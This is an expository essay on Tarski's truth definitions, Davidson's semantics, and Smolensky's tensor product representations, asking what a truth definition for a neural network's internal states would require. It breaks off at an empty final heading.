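# Truth definitions for the representations and claims of learned AI systems

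## What Tarski's truth definition does, and what a learned system would have to supply

A truth definition for a language states the condition under which each of its sentences is true. In 1933 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed how to write such definitions for a range of formal languages, the artificial languages of logic and mathematics, and logicians still follow his method. The designer of a formal language fixes its grammar and the meanings of its symbols before anyone asks which sentences are true. Neural networks, the computer programs behind today's language models, instead learn their behaviour from examples, and they compute with long lists of numbers that nobody gives a meaning beforehand. Researchers nonetheless describe these numbers as representing facts about the world, and people treat the sentences that language models write as true or false. Whether such a system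 could have a truth definition depends on what a definition like Tarski's requires.

### Two demands on a definition

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gave an informal account of his earlier work. He applied "true" and "false" to sentences rather than to beliefs or abstract propositions. The same string of words may be a true sentence in one language and false or meaningless in another, so each of his definitions covers only "true in L" for a particular language L.

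Tarski required a truth definition for a language L to be formally correct and materially adequate, meaning that it must pick out the right sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, a formally correct definition has the form "for all x, x is true if and only if φ(x)", where φ is a condition that does not contain the word "true". Tarski also wanted φ to avoid every other undefined semantic word, such as "denotes" or "means", because those words need explaining as much as "true" does. That leaves φ with the vocabulary of L, the means to describe L's expressions letter by letter, and logic with some set theory.

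Tarski's test of whether a truth definition picks out the right sentences of L is known as Convention T. A definition is adequate if it implies a T-sentence for every sentence of L. A T-sentence has the name of a sentence on the left and the sentence itself, or its translation, on the right. An example is "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." The left half mentions the sentence by quoting it, and the right half uses it to talk about snow. This no longer seems trivial when the halves belong to different languages: "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white. Each T-sentence is a partial definition of truth, good for one sentence, and Tarski described the general definition as, in a certain sense, the conjunction of them all.

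Any two truth definitions that satisfy Convention T for a language L agree on every sentence of L. Suppose the predicates "true-1" and "true-2" both satisfy it. For any sentence s of L with translation p, s is true-1 if and only if p, and s is true-2 if and only if p, so s is true-1 exactly when it is true-2. The version of Convention T in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* also requires that only sentences of L be true, so under that version the two predicates apply to exactly the same things.

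All this presupposes two languages, and the reason is the liar paradox. Let s be the sentence "s is not true". Its T-sentence reads: s is true if and only if s is not true. That is a contradiction. Tarski traced the trouble to languages that contain names for their own sentences together with the word "true" for those sentences, and in which the ordinary laws of logic hold. He would not give up the logic, so he gave up the languages. The sentences under discussion belong to an object language. The definition belongs to a metalanguage, which contains the object language or a translation of it and has a name for each of its sentences. The labels are relative, because anyone who wants to define truth for the metalanguage has to move to a further language above it. (The same reasoning underlies Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences.)

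### From a list to a recursion

A definition that meets both demands is easy to write for a language with finitely many sentences. In *Tarski's theory of truth*, Speaks (2005) gives one for a language of a hundred sentences, in the form of a list: x is true if and only if x is "S1" and S1, or x is "S2" and S2, and so on to the hundredth. If S2 is "snow is white", the second entry is 'x is "snow is white" and snow is white'. The list implies all hundred T-sentences and contains no semantic words. Tarski's 1933 paper included a definition of this kind, and on Speaks's reading, Tarski's only objection to such lists was that they do not generalise.

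The list can't cover every sentence once the language includes "not" and "and", because a speaker can apply these words repeatedly to produce infinitely many sentences. A recursive definition can cover them all by keeping the list for the hundred simple sentences and adding two rules: "not x" is true if and only if x is not true, and "x and y" is true if and only if x is true and y is true. Applied one step at a time, these rules reduce a sentence of any length to entries on the list.

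An expression like "the mother of" can also be repeated without limit ("the mother of the mother of Jane"). This produces infinitely many simple sentences, so the definition has to account for their internal structure. "n is F" is true if and only if the object that n designates satisfies "is F", and a small separate recursion defines designation. Quantifiers, which are words such as "something" and "everything", pose a harder problem because "Something is red" contains no shorter sentence. Removing "something" leaves "x is red", which is neither true nor false until x stands for a particular thing. The variable x is free in that formula, meaning that no quantifier governs it.

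A formula with free variables is neither true nor false, so Tarski applied the recursion to another relation, satisfaction, and then used it to define truth. Snow, for example, satisfies "x is white", but grass does not. Satisfaction applies to formulas with or without free variables, so the recursion can cover both.

### Three cities

A small example language shows how the parts fit together. Its domain, the collection of things it is about, consists of Paris, Lyon and Rome. Its predicates are "French", which holds of Paris and Lyon, and "Capital", which holds of Paris and Rome. It also has the variable x, negation ¬ ("not"), conjunction ∧ ("and") and the existential quantifier ∃x ("there is at least one x such that"). The metalanguage is English.

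An assignment is a choice of a city for x to stand for, and a(x) is the city that assignment a gives to x. With one variable and three cities, there are three assignments. In a language with more variables, an assignment has to choose an object for each one, and Tarski used infinite sequences of objects so that every variable would have one. The definition has five clauses, in which F and G stand for any formulas.

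1. Atoms: a satisfies "French(x)" if and only if a(x) is French, and a satisfies "Capital(x)" if and only if a(x) is a capital.
2. Negation: a satisfies ¬F if and only if a does not satisfy F.
3. Conjunction: a satisfies F ∧ G if and only if a satisfies F and a satisfies G.
4. Existential quantifier: a satisfies ∃x F if and only if some assignment that differs from a at most in the city it gives to x satisfies F.
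5. Truth: a sentence, which is a formula with no free variable, is true if and only if every assignment satisfies it.

"Something is French and not a capital" becomes ∃x (French(x) ∧ ¬Capital(x)). Clauses 1 to 3 determine whether each of the three assignments satisfies the part inside the brackets.

| x stands for | French(x) | Capital(x) | ¬Capital(x) | French(x) ∧ ¬Capital(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
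| Paris | satisfied | satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied |
| Lyon | satisfied | not satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Rome | not satisfied | satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied |

For the quantifier, clause 4 allows a change in what x stands for. The bracketed formula holds when x stands for Lyon, so the Paris and Rome assignments satisfy the whole sentence after x is changed to Lyon, and the Lyon assignment satisfies it without a change. Since all three assignments satisfy the sentence, it is true by clause 5.

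Under clause 5, an assignment of Rome to x can satisfy a sentence about something French, because the quantifier makes the city originally assigned to x irrelevant. Therefore, either every assignment satisfies a sentence or none does. Every city in the domain is French or a capital, so no assignment satisfies "Something is neither French nor a capital", and the sentence is false.

The clauses alone, without any facts about particular cities, imply that "∃x (French(x) ∧ ¬Capital(x))" is true if and only if some city in the domain is French and is not a capital. This is the T-sentence that Convention T requires, and its right-hand side contains neither "true" nor "satisfies". Concluding that the sentence is true also took knowledge of geography. A truth definition specifies what it is for a sentence to be true, but it doesn't in general provide a method for finding out which sentences are true.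 Tarski made the related point that in mathematical theories, except very elementary ones, every provable sentence is true but some true sentences have no proof.

Even in this example, truth has to be defined through satisfaction. Imagine a different map on which only Paris is French and the capitals are as before. "Something is French" is still true, because of Paris, and "something is not a capital" is still true, because of Lyon, but "something is French and not a capital" is now false. The truth values of the two shorter sentences therefore do not determine the truth value of the longer one. It depends on which cities satisfy which formula, as recorded in the columns of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Tarski's definition of satisfaction compositional, meaning that which assignments satisfy a compound formula depends only on the rule that forms the compound and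 on which assignments satisfy its immediate parts. Replacing "Capital(x)" with any formula that has the same column would therefore leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

The clauses define satisfaction for long formulas in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones, so the word "satisfaction" still occurs on both sides, which Tarski's first demand forbids. We can fix this with set theory or a higher-order logic that can quantify over relations. A relation between assignments and formulas is a satisfaction relation if it obeys clauses 1 to 4 throughout. Induction on the length of formulas proves that there is exactly one such relation. We can then define satisfaction without circularity by saying that an assignment a satisfies a formula F if and only if some satisfaction relation holds between them.

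### What the base clauses leave out

A definition is extensionally correct if it applies to exactly the right items, even if it doesn't explain why they are the right ones. Extensional correctness can be easy to achieve. Suppose we replace the clause for "Capital" with one on which a satisfies "Capital(x)" if and only if a(x) is Paris or a(x) is Rome. Every sentence of the three-city language keeps its truth value. But if the French government moved to Lyon, the new clause would give wrong results and the old one would not. The new clause also fails Convention T, strictly taken, because "is Paris or Rome" does not translate "is a capital".

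Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, argued that Tarski's own base clauses, the clauses for the simplest expressions, are also lists, but of words rather than the cities listed in the clause just given. The base clause can be written without a list: an assignment a satisfies "Capital(x)" if and only if the predicate "Capital" applies to a(x). One clause of this form would serve for every predicate in the language, but it contains the semantic phrase "applies to", and Tarski had ruled out such phrases. He instead translated each predicate into the metalanguage and wrote a separate clause for each. Together, these clauses give an account of application: a predicate e applies to an object o if and only if e is "French" and o is French, or e is "Capital" and o is a capital. His account of German names has the same form: a name N denotes o if and only if N is "Frankreich" and o is France,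 or N is "Deutschland" and o is Germany, and so on for the rest of the vocabulary.

Field compared Tarski's definition of denotation with a list of chemical valences. The valence of an element is a whole number that indicates, roughly, which other elements it will combine with and in what proportions. A chemist of the late nineteenth century could have "defined" valence by writing that an element E has valence n if and only if E is potassium and n is +1, or E is sulphur and n is −2, and so on for every other element. Each entry would have been right, but nobody would have thought that the list explained valence or showed it to be a physical property. The explanation came early in the twentieth century, when scientists found the features of atomic structure that determine an element's valence. If all such attempts had failed, chemists would eventually have had to give up either the concept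 of valence or the idea that chemical facts rest on physical ones, even if they had the list. Field added that by the standard Tarski applied to denotation, one could show witchcraft to be compatible with physics, because as long as witches have cast only finitely many spells, a list of the witches and their victims defines "casts a spell on".

The objection does not count against the recursive part of Tarski's definition. Valence has a recursive part too. The valence of a group of atoms depends on the valences of its elements and on how they fit together, and the rules that state this dependence are real chemistry. Tarski's clauses for "not", "and" and the quantifiers are likewise a real part of a theory of truth, and Field called Tarski's results extremely important. On this account, Tarski reduced truth to primitive denotation, Field's term for the relation between a simple word and the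 thing it names or the things it applies to, but he did not explain primitive denotation itself.

Field also pointed out that the clause with "applies to" works in more cases than Tarski's list. If speakers coin a new name, the list is out of date, but a general clause ("a name denotes what it denotes") still works. The general clause can also handle a sentence like "John takes grass", which may mean that one John smokes marijuana or that another steals lawn material. The clause is then stated for particular utterances, and a separate theory of denotation is needed to determine which John and which sort of grass a given utterance is about.

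One candidate for that separate theory was Bertrand Russell's, which tied names to descriptions. On his view, "Cicero" picks out whoever denounced Catiline, and the chain of descriptions ends in things the speaker knows by direct acquaintance. Field found this wildly implausible. He put more hope in the causal theories that Saul Kripke and others were then developing, on which "Cicero" denotes Cicero because speakers handed the name down in a chain that began with people who had dealings with the man. Field admitted, though, that nobody expected a purely causal theory to succeed. Historians have since disputed whether Tarski ever aimed at the kind of reduction that Field found missing, and Field himself later dropped the objection as he moved towards deflationism, the view that truth needs no such substantial explanation. Despite both developments, the question of what makes a term denote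 something is hard to set aside for a system whose internal states have no agreed meaning. Tarski could write the entry for "Deutschland" because he knew German, but nobody starts out knowing the language, if there is one, of a network's internal states.

### Davidson's reversal

Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth. In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson (1967) reversed this by taking truth as understood and using T-sentences to state what sentences mean.

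Davidson wanted to explain how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words. There must be some such dependence because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, speakers are finite yet understand indefinitely many sentences. The obvious approach assigns each word an entity as its meaning and then combines the entities. Davidson thought that the entities added nothing to the explanation, and he illustrated this with the series "Annette", "the father of Annette", "the father of the father of Annette" and so on. Two rules cover the whole series: "Annette" refers to Annette, and "the father of" followed by a term t refers to the father of the person to whom t refers. These rules determine what every term in the series refers to without assigning an entity to "the father of".

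The corresponding theory for sentences would have to yield, for each sentence s, a theorem of the form "s means that p". Davidson expected the words "means that" to raise logical problems as hard as the ones the theory was supposed to solve, so he asked instead for theorems of the form "s is T if and only if p", where p is s itself or a translation of it. Any predicate T that meets this requirement applies to exactly the true sentences. The requirement is Tarski's Convention T, which Davidson reached by starting from meaning. In his sense, a theory of meaning for a language is then a recursive definition of truth for it, and to know the truth conditions of all its sentences is, in one good sense, to understand the language. He regarded such a theory as empirical, because one can check whether a sample of the T-sentences it implies are right. This check is trivial only when the language is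 one's own.

Davidson required a theory of meaning based on truth to get every sentence right, and to do so on the basis of the sentence's structure. He was answering the objection that truth conditions aren't enough to give a sentence's meaning. For example, "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is true because both halves are true, but it doesn't explain what "snow is white" means. The words "snow" and "white" also appear in many other sentences, and it is hard to see how a theory that implied this statement about grass could be right about all of them. If one were, Davidson thought, it would lack nothing essential to meaning.

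The strength of the reply depends on how much language the interpreter has to get right, and it can fail for a language as small as the three-city one. Suppose that an interpreter who does not know the language translates "French" as "is a capital" and "Capital" as "is French". "Something is French and not a capital" is then true because of Rome instead of Lyon, but it is still true. Every other sentence in the language also keeps its truth value, because swapping the two predicates has the same effect as swapping Lyon and Rome, and the language distinguishes those cities only by which predicate applies to each. Adding names would not help, since the interpreter could swap "Lyon" and "Rome" as well. The wrong translation preserves the structure and truth value of every sentence, so the interpreter needs another kind of evidence to detect the error, such as the fact that people say "French"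 when they are standing in Lyon but not in Rome.

### What a network offers in place of words

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer feeds the next. A layer's activations for a given input, listed in order, form its activation vector, which has thousands of entries in a large language model. Training sets the weights. A program compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the desired output is the next word or word fragment. Nobody specifies at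 any point that a particular unit stands for, say, Lyon.

A designer could give each city its own unit, so that Paris is the vector (1, 0, 0), Lyon is (0, 1, 0) and Rome is (0, 0, 1). This is a local representation, in which each unit stands for one thing. A distributed representation spreads each thing over many units and uses each unit to represent many things. In a toy version with two units, which the designer can still label "French" and "capital", Paris is (1, 1), Lyon is (1, 0) and Rome is (0, 1). Training gives no such labels. In a trained network, the vector for Paris might begin 0.7, −1.2, 0.4, and being French may correspond to a weighted combination of hundreds of units, none of which means anything in particular on its own.

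Suppose a researcher finds a combination of activations that is high when the input is about Paris or Lyon and low when it is about Rome, and writes the base clause "this combination applies to French cities." On Field's view, that clause is one entry in a valence table, even if it is right about every city the researcher tries. Field would still ask for the facts, stated without semantic words, that make the combination apply to French cities and not, say, to cities whose names often appear near French words. Those facts would have to concern either the weights, the training text and how that text came to be connected with the cities, or the use that later layers make of the combination. The prospects of finding them are better than they were for German in that an engineer with access to the network can read every weight and activation, but worse in that a language model is connected to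 Lyon almost entirely through what people have written about it.

Davidson would ask for a finite theory that assigns truth conditions to everything in the system that is true or false, rather than asking what one unit or combination stands for by itself. He would judge the theory as a whole, by whether its T-sentences are right. This is more lenient about the base clauses but stricter about structure, because the theory needs parts that recur across truth-bearers and make the same contribution each time. Words play this role in written sentences, but nothing guarantees that the entries of an activation vector, or the parts produced by any other way of dividing it up, behave like words. The theory also needs enough evidence to rule out dictionaries like the one that exchanged "French" and "Capital", and a few hundred test statements labeled "true" or "false" may not be nearly enough.

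Anyone who proposes a definition of truth for a learned system therefore has to answer four questions. Each has a short answer for the three cities.

1. What are the truth-bearers, the things that are true or false? In the three-city language they are the formulas without free variables. In a network they might be the state of all the units at once, the activation vector of one layer, some part of that vector, or the sentence that the network writes. A proposal that slides from one of these to another has changed the object language without notice.
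2. What do the base clauses say, and what makes them right? For the three cities English supplies the clauses, because "French" and "capital" are English words with a settled use. For a network somebody has to supply an interpretation map, a rule that assigns contents such as objects or propositions to states. The map may be a stipulation by the designer, a pattern found in data, or the outcome of a theory of the kind Field wanted, and the three carry very different weight.
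3. What are the composition clauses? Tarski has one for each way of forming a compound. The counterpart in a network would be an operation on states that does for them what "not", "and" and "something" do for formulas. Without one, a method that sorts states into true and false is closer to Speaks's list of a hundred sentences than to a definition, even if it happens to do well on the hundred and first.
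4. How does anyone check that the result is correct? Convention T compares the definition with translations that are already in hand. For activation vectors nobody has the translations, so researchers have to make do with something else: labels that people have attached to the input, agreement with what the system goes on to write, or the effect on its output when they alter the activations. The first of these checks sees only truth values, and truth values could not tell Lyon from Rome.

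## Tensor products: sentence structure inside an activation vector

Tarski's clause for "and" works because a conjunction contains the two shorter formulas it joins. An activation vector does not obviously have parts of this kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the states of connectionist models, which are neural networks meant to explain the mind, have no such parts. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a method for building the structure of a sentence into a vector by multiplication.

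### The charge that networks lack constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A & B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P & Q" appears, it writes P. Its expression "A & B" contains the expression "A", and the same rule works on conjunctions of any length. The second machine is a network with one node labeled "A & B" and another labeled "A", wired so that the first excites the second. It reaches the same result, but the "A & B" node is only causally linked to the "A" node and does not contain it. The label "A & B" has parts, but it belongs to the researcher's diagram, and relabeling every node would not change how the network runs.

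A truth definition for the tape machine can use Tarski's clause for conjunction. A definition for the network would need a separate entry for each node, like the list of a hundred sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mapping from expressions to physical states that first assigns a state to each simple symbol and then builds the state for "P & Q" from the states for P and Q, always by the same physical relation. They noted in a footnote that this type of mapping is familiar from Tarski's definition of an interpretation.

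Spreading a representation over many units does not answer the charge, because a pattern of activity over a thousand units can be as indivisible in meaning as a single node. Even if the parts have meanings, they may not be constituents. Suppose a network represents a cup by a set of features that includes "has a handle". That feature is related to the meaning of "cup", but it isn't a constituent of the symbol in the way that "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary".

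Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered representing a whole sentence by a set of features, such as "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient", where the agent acts and the patient is acted on. This fails when someone holds two beliefs at once, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish these sentences, but then the network would need about as many primitive features as the language has sentences. Giving the features an internal grammar would avoid this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded that as conceding their point. They accepted that engineers can wire a network to implement an ordinary symbol-processing computer, but said the network would then be only the hardware for the kind of theory they already defended.

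### Multiplying fillers by roles

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) set out to give networks structured representations without making the networks mere implementations of symbolic systems. He divided a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "Cain hits Abel", Cain fills the role of agent and Abel the role of patient. Each filler and role has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r. The result is the tensor product f ⊗ r, which can be written as a matrix with a row for each entry of f and a column for each entry of r. The sum of these bindings, f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ and so on, represents the whole structure.

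Let Cain be (1, 0) and Abel (0, 1), and let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). Suppose "hits" is the only verb, so it needs no vector. For "Cain hits Abel", binding Cain to agent puts a 1 in the first row and first column, and binding Abel to patient puts a 1 in the second row and second column. Exchanging the two people moves both 1s.

| Sentence | First row | Second row | Plain sum of the fillers |
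|---|---|---|---|
| Cain hits Abel | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Abel hits Cain | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Adding the vectors for Cain and Abel without roles gives (1, 1) for both sentences, which loses the information about who hit whom. The matrices keep that information, and multiplying a matrix by the agent vector (1, 0) recovers the agent. To do this, each row is multiplied entry by entry with (1, 0), and the products in that row are added. The matrix for "Cain hits Abel" gives (1, 0), which is Cain, and the matrix for "Abel hits Cain" gives (0, 1), which is Abel.

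This example is unusually simple because each role has its own unit. The first column is in effect a register for the agent. Most earlier connectionist models stored structured data in such registers. Smolensky wanted to avoid them so that role vectors could overlap as freely as filler vectors.

Suppose the patient role is (0.6, 0.8) and everything else stays the same. The matrix for "Cain hits Abel" now has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the agent vector (1, 0) gives (1, 0.6), which is Cain plus 0.6 of Abel. Abel leaks into the answer because the two role vectors are no longer at right angles. Smolensky proved that the size of the leak, relative to the correct filler, is the cosine of the angle between the roles times the ratio of their lengths. Here both roles have length 1 and the cosine is 0.6, so the leak is 0.6.

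The leak can be cancelled by multiplying the matrix by a vector whose product with the agent role is 1 and whose product with the patient role is 0. The vector (1, −0.75) meets both conditions; its product with the patient role is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives (1, 0), which is exactly Cain. For the patient, the vector (0, 1.25) gives (0, 1), which is Abel. Smolensky called these unbinding vectors and showed that they exist whenever the roles in use are linearly independent, that is, when no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A network with n independent roles therefore needs at least n role units. If there are more roles than role units, or if the uncorrected role vectors are used, recovery is only approximate.

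### A truth clause for the matrix

With the unbinding vectors in hand, it takes only two clauses to define truth for these matrices.

1. Denotation: a vector v denotes a person x if and only if v is (1, 0) and x is Cain, or v is (0, 1) and x is Abel.
2. Truth: a matrix M is true if and only if M times (1, −0.75) denotes some x, M times (0, 1.25) denotes some y, and x hits y.

The clauses imply that the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is true if and only if Cain hits Abel. This is a T-sentence with a matrix on the left in place of a quoted sentence. The first clause defines every semantic word that the clauses use, so they meet Tarski's demand on form. They use arithmetic on the matrix's entries where a definition for written sentences would use the spelling of words.

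This definition applies to the matrices themselves, in the sense that its tensor clauses never pass through a sentence of the object language. Some codes would allow only a definition that decodes each vector into English and then defines truth for the English sentence. If a designer gave every sentence an arbitrary vector and kept a table of the pairs, then "a vector is true if and only if the sentence next to it in the table is true" would satisfy Convention T but reveal nothing about the vectors. The table would also need a separate entry for every sentence. A thousand names make a million sentences about who hits whom, so the table would need a million entries, while the tensor definition would need a thousand entries for denotation and still only one clause for truth.

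However, the numbers do not determine whether this definition is the right one. If we exchange the two unbinding vectors in the second clause, the same matrix is true if and only if Abel hits Cain, and the new definition is equally compact and well formed. Smolensky can reject it because he chose which vector represents the agent role. Because nobody makes that choice in a trained network, we would have to justify preferring one definition by how the network uses the activation vector. For instance, later layers might treat whatever (1, −0.75) recovers as the one doing the hitting. A trained network will also rarely produce exactly (1, 0), so someone would have to decide how close a result must be to Cain's vector to denote Cain. That decision would affect which matrices have a truth value.

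Conjunction causes a further problem. Smolensky followed the connectionist custom of representing "p and q" by adding the representations of p and q. With the simple roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) used earlier, the matrices for "Cain hits Abel" and "Abel hits Cain" add up to a matrix in which every entry is 1. But the matrix for "Cain hits Cain" has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), the matrix for "Abel hits Abel" has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their sum is the same. The two conjunctions therefore have the same representation, even though one is true when the brothers hit each other and the other when each hits himself. Fodor and Pylyshyn found this confusion in sets of features, and Smolensky pointed out a version of it for pairs of letters.

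He also described a way round it by defining the role by its neighbour. Cain is bound to the role "one who hits Abel" instead of "agent", and Abel's own vector represents that role. "Cain hits Abel" becomes Cain ⊗ Abel, with a single 1 in the first row and second column. The brothers who hit each other now give the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the brothers who hit themselves give (1, 0) and (0, 1). This matrix is a table of who hits whom, and it is the starting point for tensors that encode the relations and quantifiers of first-order logic. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the number of specific roles to grow without limit, but these roles do not have to be primitive, because the network can build them by multiplying vectors it already has.

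Smolensky also interpreted individual units in terms of truth. If one unit indicates whether a predicate holds of an object and another does the same for a second predicate, the unit for their product indicates whether both hold of that object. When the products for several objects are added, this unit's activity is the number of objects for which both predicates hold. In the example of the three cities, the unit for "French" and "not a capital" receives 0 from Paris, 1 from Lyon and 0 from Rome. On the alternative map, where only Paris is French, it would receive 0 from all three, so its activity distinguishes the two maps, which the truth values of the two shorter sentences could not do.

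Addition, though, can express only "and", and only at the outermost level. To include "not" or "or", the designer has to treat the operator as a filler and bind the whole matrix for each sentence it governs to a further role. Smolensky's method permits this because a tensor product can itself be bound in another product. The clause for negation could then copy Tarski's. If the unbinding vector for the operator role recovers "not", the whole is true if and only if what fills the other role is not true. With two-entry roles, each embedding doubles the size of the representation, so a sentence that takes four numbers takes eight after one embedding and sixteen after two.

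### Whether the constituents cause anything

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin 1991, first published in 1990) accepts that one can compute constituents from Smolensky's vectors but denies that the constituents are really there. The objection is easiest to see if the vectors for Cain and Abel overlap, as do the vectors for their roles. If both Abel and the patient role are (0.6, 0.8), the matrix for "Cain hits Abel" has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). It is the sum of the binding for Cain, whose only nonzero entry is a 1, and the binding for Abel, with entries of 0.36, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64. The unbinding vectors still recover both people exactly. But the network has only four units, each holding one entry of the summed matrix, and no unit or group of units holds either binding separately. When a classical machine writes "Cain hits Abel", it also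 writes "Cain", and the written word can trigger the next step. Fodor and McLaughlin hold that a constituent cannot trigger anything if it exists only as a term in an analyst's sum.

The simplest reply is that the network can do the arithmetic. A layer with weights 1 and −0.75 in the right places computes the agent's vector in one step, and later layers can respond to it. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, thought this reply correct but not very interesting, because a network that must extract the constituents before using them is in essence implementing a classical symbol processor, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had said it would.

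Van Gelder questioned the assumption that a whole must contain its parts, and distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In a concatenative scheme, such as written English, the symbol for the whole includes the symbols for its parts. In a functional scheme, the whole need not contain its parts, but reliable procedures must be able to build it from them and recover them from it. For example, let Cain be 1 and Abel 2, and encode a sentence as 2 to the power of the agent times 3 to the power of the patient. "Cain hits Abel" is then 2 × 9 = 18, and "Abel hits Cain" is 4 × 3 = 12. Factorising 18 recovers both people, but neither the numeral "18" nor a pile of eighteen pebbles contains a part that stands for Cain. Van Gelder argued that connectionist representations can be functionally compositional without implementing a classical language of thought.

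A recursive truth definition needs only the functional kind. Tarski's clauses require that every compound decompose in exactly one way, but they do not require that its parts be present inside it. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection therefore does not prevent the definition from being written. It bears on whether the definition describes something that affects how the network operates or only a decoding available to an observer. That same consideration would also decide between the clause on which Cain hits Abel and the clause on which Abel hits Cain.

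Some operations use the structure without extracting a constituent. Multiplying the matrix for "Cain hits Abel" in the overlapping code by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) gives the matrix with rows (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0), which is exactly the representation of "Abel hits Cain". The same multiplication swaps the two people in any sentence of this form, without producing a separate vector for either of them.

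In that example the designer chooses the matrix, but Chalmers had shown in 1990 that a network can learn an operation of this kind. He used active sentences like "John loves Michael" and passives like "Michael is loved by John". With five possible words each for subject, verb and object, there were 125 sentences of each type. He first trained an encoder, Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, to compress the tree structure of each sentence into 13 numbers and reconstruct the sentence from them. He then trained a second network on 75 sentence pairs to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive. When he tested it on the other 50 pairs, all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. A network trained in the opposite direction did equally well.

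A network that had only memorised 75 pairs should have failed on the rest, so the result is good evidence that the second network responded to structure in the codes. It also contradicts the claim that structure-sensitive processing needs explicit constituents. The result is less informative about truth. The network learned to preserve truth only because the active and passive sentences in each training pair have the same truth condition, and nothing in the experiment connected the 13 numbers with John, Michael or love.

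Fodor and McLaughlin had a second argument, which no single demonstration could answer. Human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They took this to be a law and asked why networks should obey it. A designer can wire a network to represent "aRb" exactly when it can represent "bRa", but could just as easily wire it to represent "aRb" exactly when it can represent something unrelated. Chalmers replied that a differently wired brain might not be systematic either. He said a connectionist theory has to explain why normal development leads to the right wiring, and admitted that nobody had yet explained it. Hadley observed that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis were right, it would probably count against every existing connectionist system, not just Smolensky's.

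Chalmers found a flaw in the original 1988 argument as well. It generalizes from networks with one node per concept to all networks, including those that implement a symbol processor. As stated, it would prove that even these lack compositional meaning, which nobody believes. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agreed that the argument fails but held that its conclusion survives the counterexamples of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. McLaughlin was still replying to Smolensky seven years after the first exchange, in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* lists tensor products among the hybrid designs that are hard to classify as implementing symbols or replacing them, and suggests that whether the brain processes symbols may be a matter of degree.

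### What trained networks learned

The later evidence concerns how well a network generalises beyond its training examples. Chalmers had trained his encoder on all 250 sentences, so only the second network was tested on new ones. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that the encoder generalised poorly when he trained it on a random sample. The paper attributes this to the codes he chose for individual words, not to the encoder's design, and reports perfect generalisation with different codes.

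Hadley classified networks by the kinds of new sentence they can handle. *Content, Context and Connectionist Networks* (Niklasson and Boden, 1999) summarises his scheme. A weakly systematic network handles new sentences in which every word occupies a position it also occupied in training. A strongly systematic network also handles embedded clauses and words in positions they never occupied in training. Chalmers's result almost certainly shows only weak systematicity. Each word appeared in a given position in 25 of the 125 active sentences, so it would have been missing from that position in training only if all 25 were among the 50 test sentences. Hadley concluded that none of the early counterexamples was strongly systematic, with one possible exception by Niklasson and van Gelder. He classed it as borderline because a separate network had already given words of the same grammatical type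 similar vectors.

Networks with built-in tensor products do not have this difficulty. The unbinding vector (1, −0.75) depends only on the roles, so it recovers a person who has never been an agent as accurately as it recovers Cain. In simulations, Phillips and Halford found that tensor networks generalised as far as human subjects, but two common kinds of trained network, feedforward and simple recurrent, did not. This supports Smolensky's code as a description of what people can do, but it doesn't show that training produces the code, because the designer of a tensor network supplies the multiplication.

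Learned codes can still be sensitive to a good deal of grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in sentences built from 23 words. The network learned that "man" requires "runs" even when a clause about dogs chasing cats comes between them, and it handled sentences not in the training set. Gary Marcus objected that such networks fail when the vocabulary is new, and Steven Phillips replied that classical architectures do no better.

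To test directly for tensor products in a trained network, such as a language model, a researcher would collect its activation vectors for many sentences and look for filler and role vectors whose products add up to them. A close fit would not be enough, because a looser model, with unrelated vectors for "Abel as agent" and "Abel as patient", might fit just as well. Those two vectors would share only the researcher's label. A truth definition needs the same vector for Abel in both roles, because one entry for denotation is supposed to serve for both. The researcher would also have to change the network's state, replacing Cain's binding to the agent role with Abel's, and check whether the network then answers "Abel" when asked who did the hitting. That answer would be evidence that the network uses the role as the truth clause does, which successful decoding alone cannot establish.

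## Network states read as propositions

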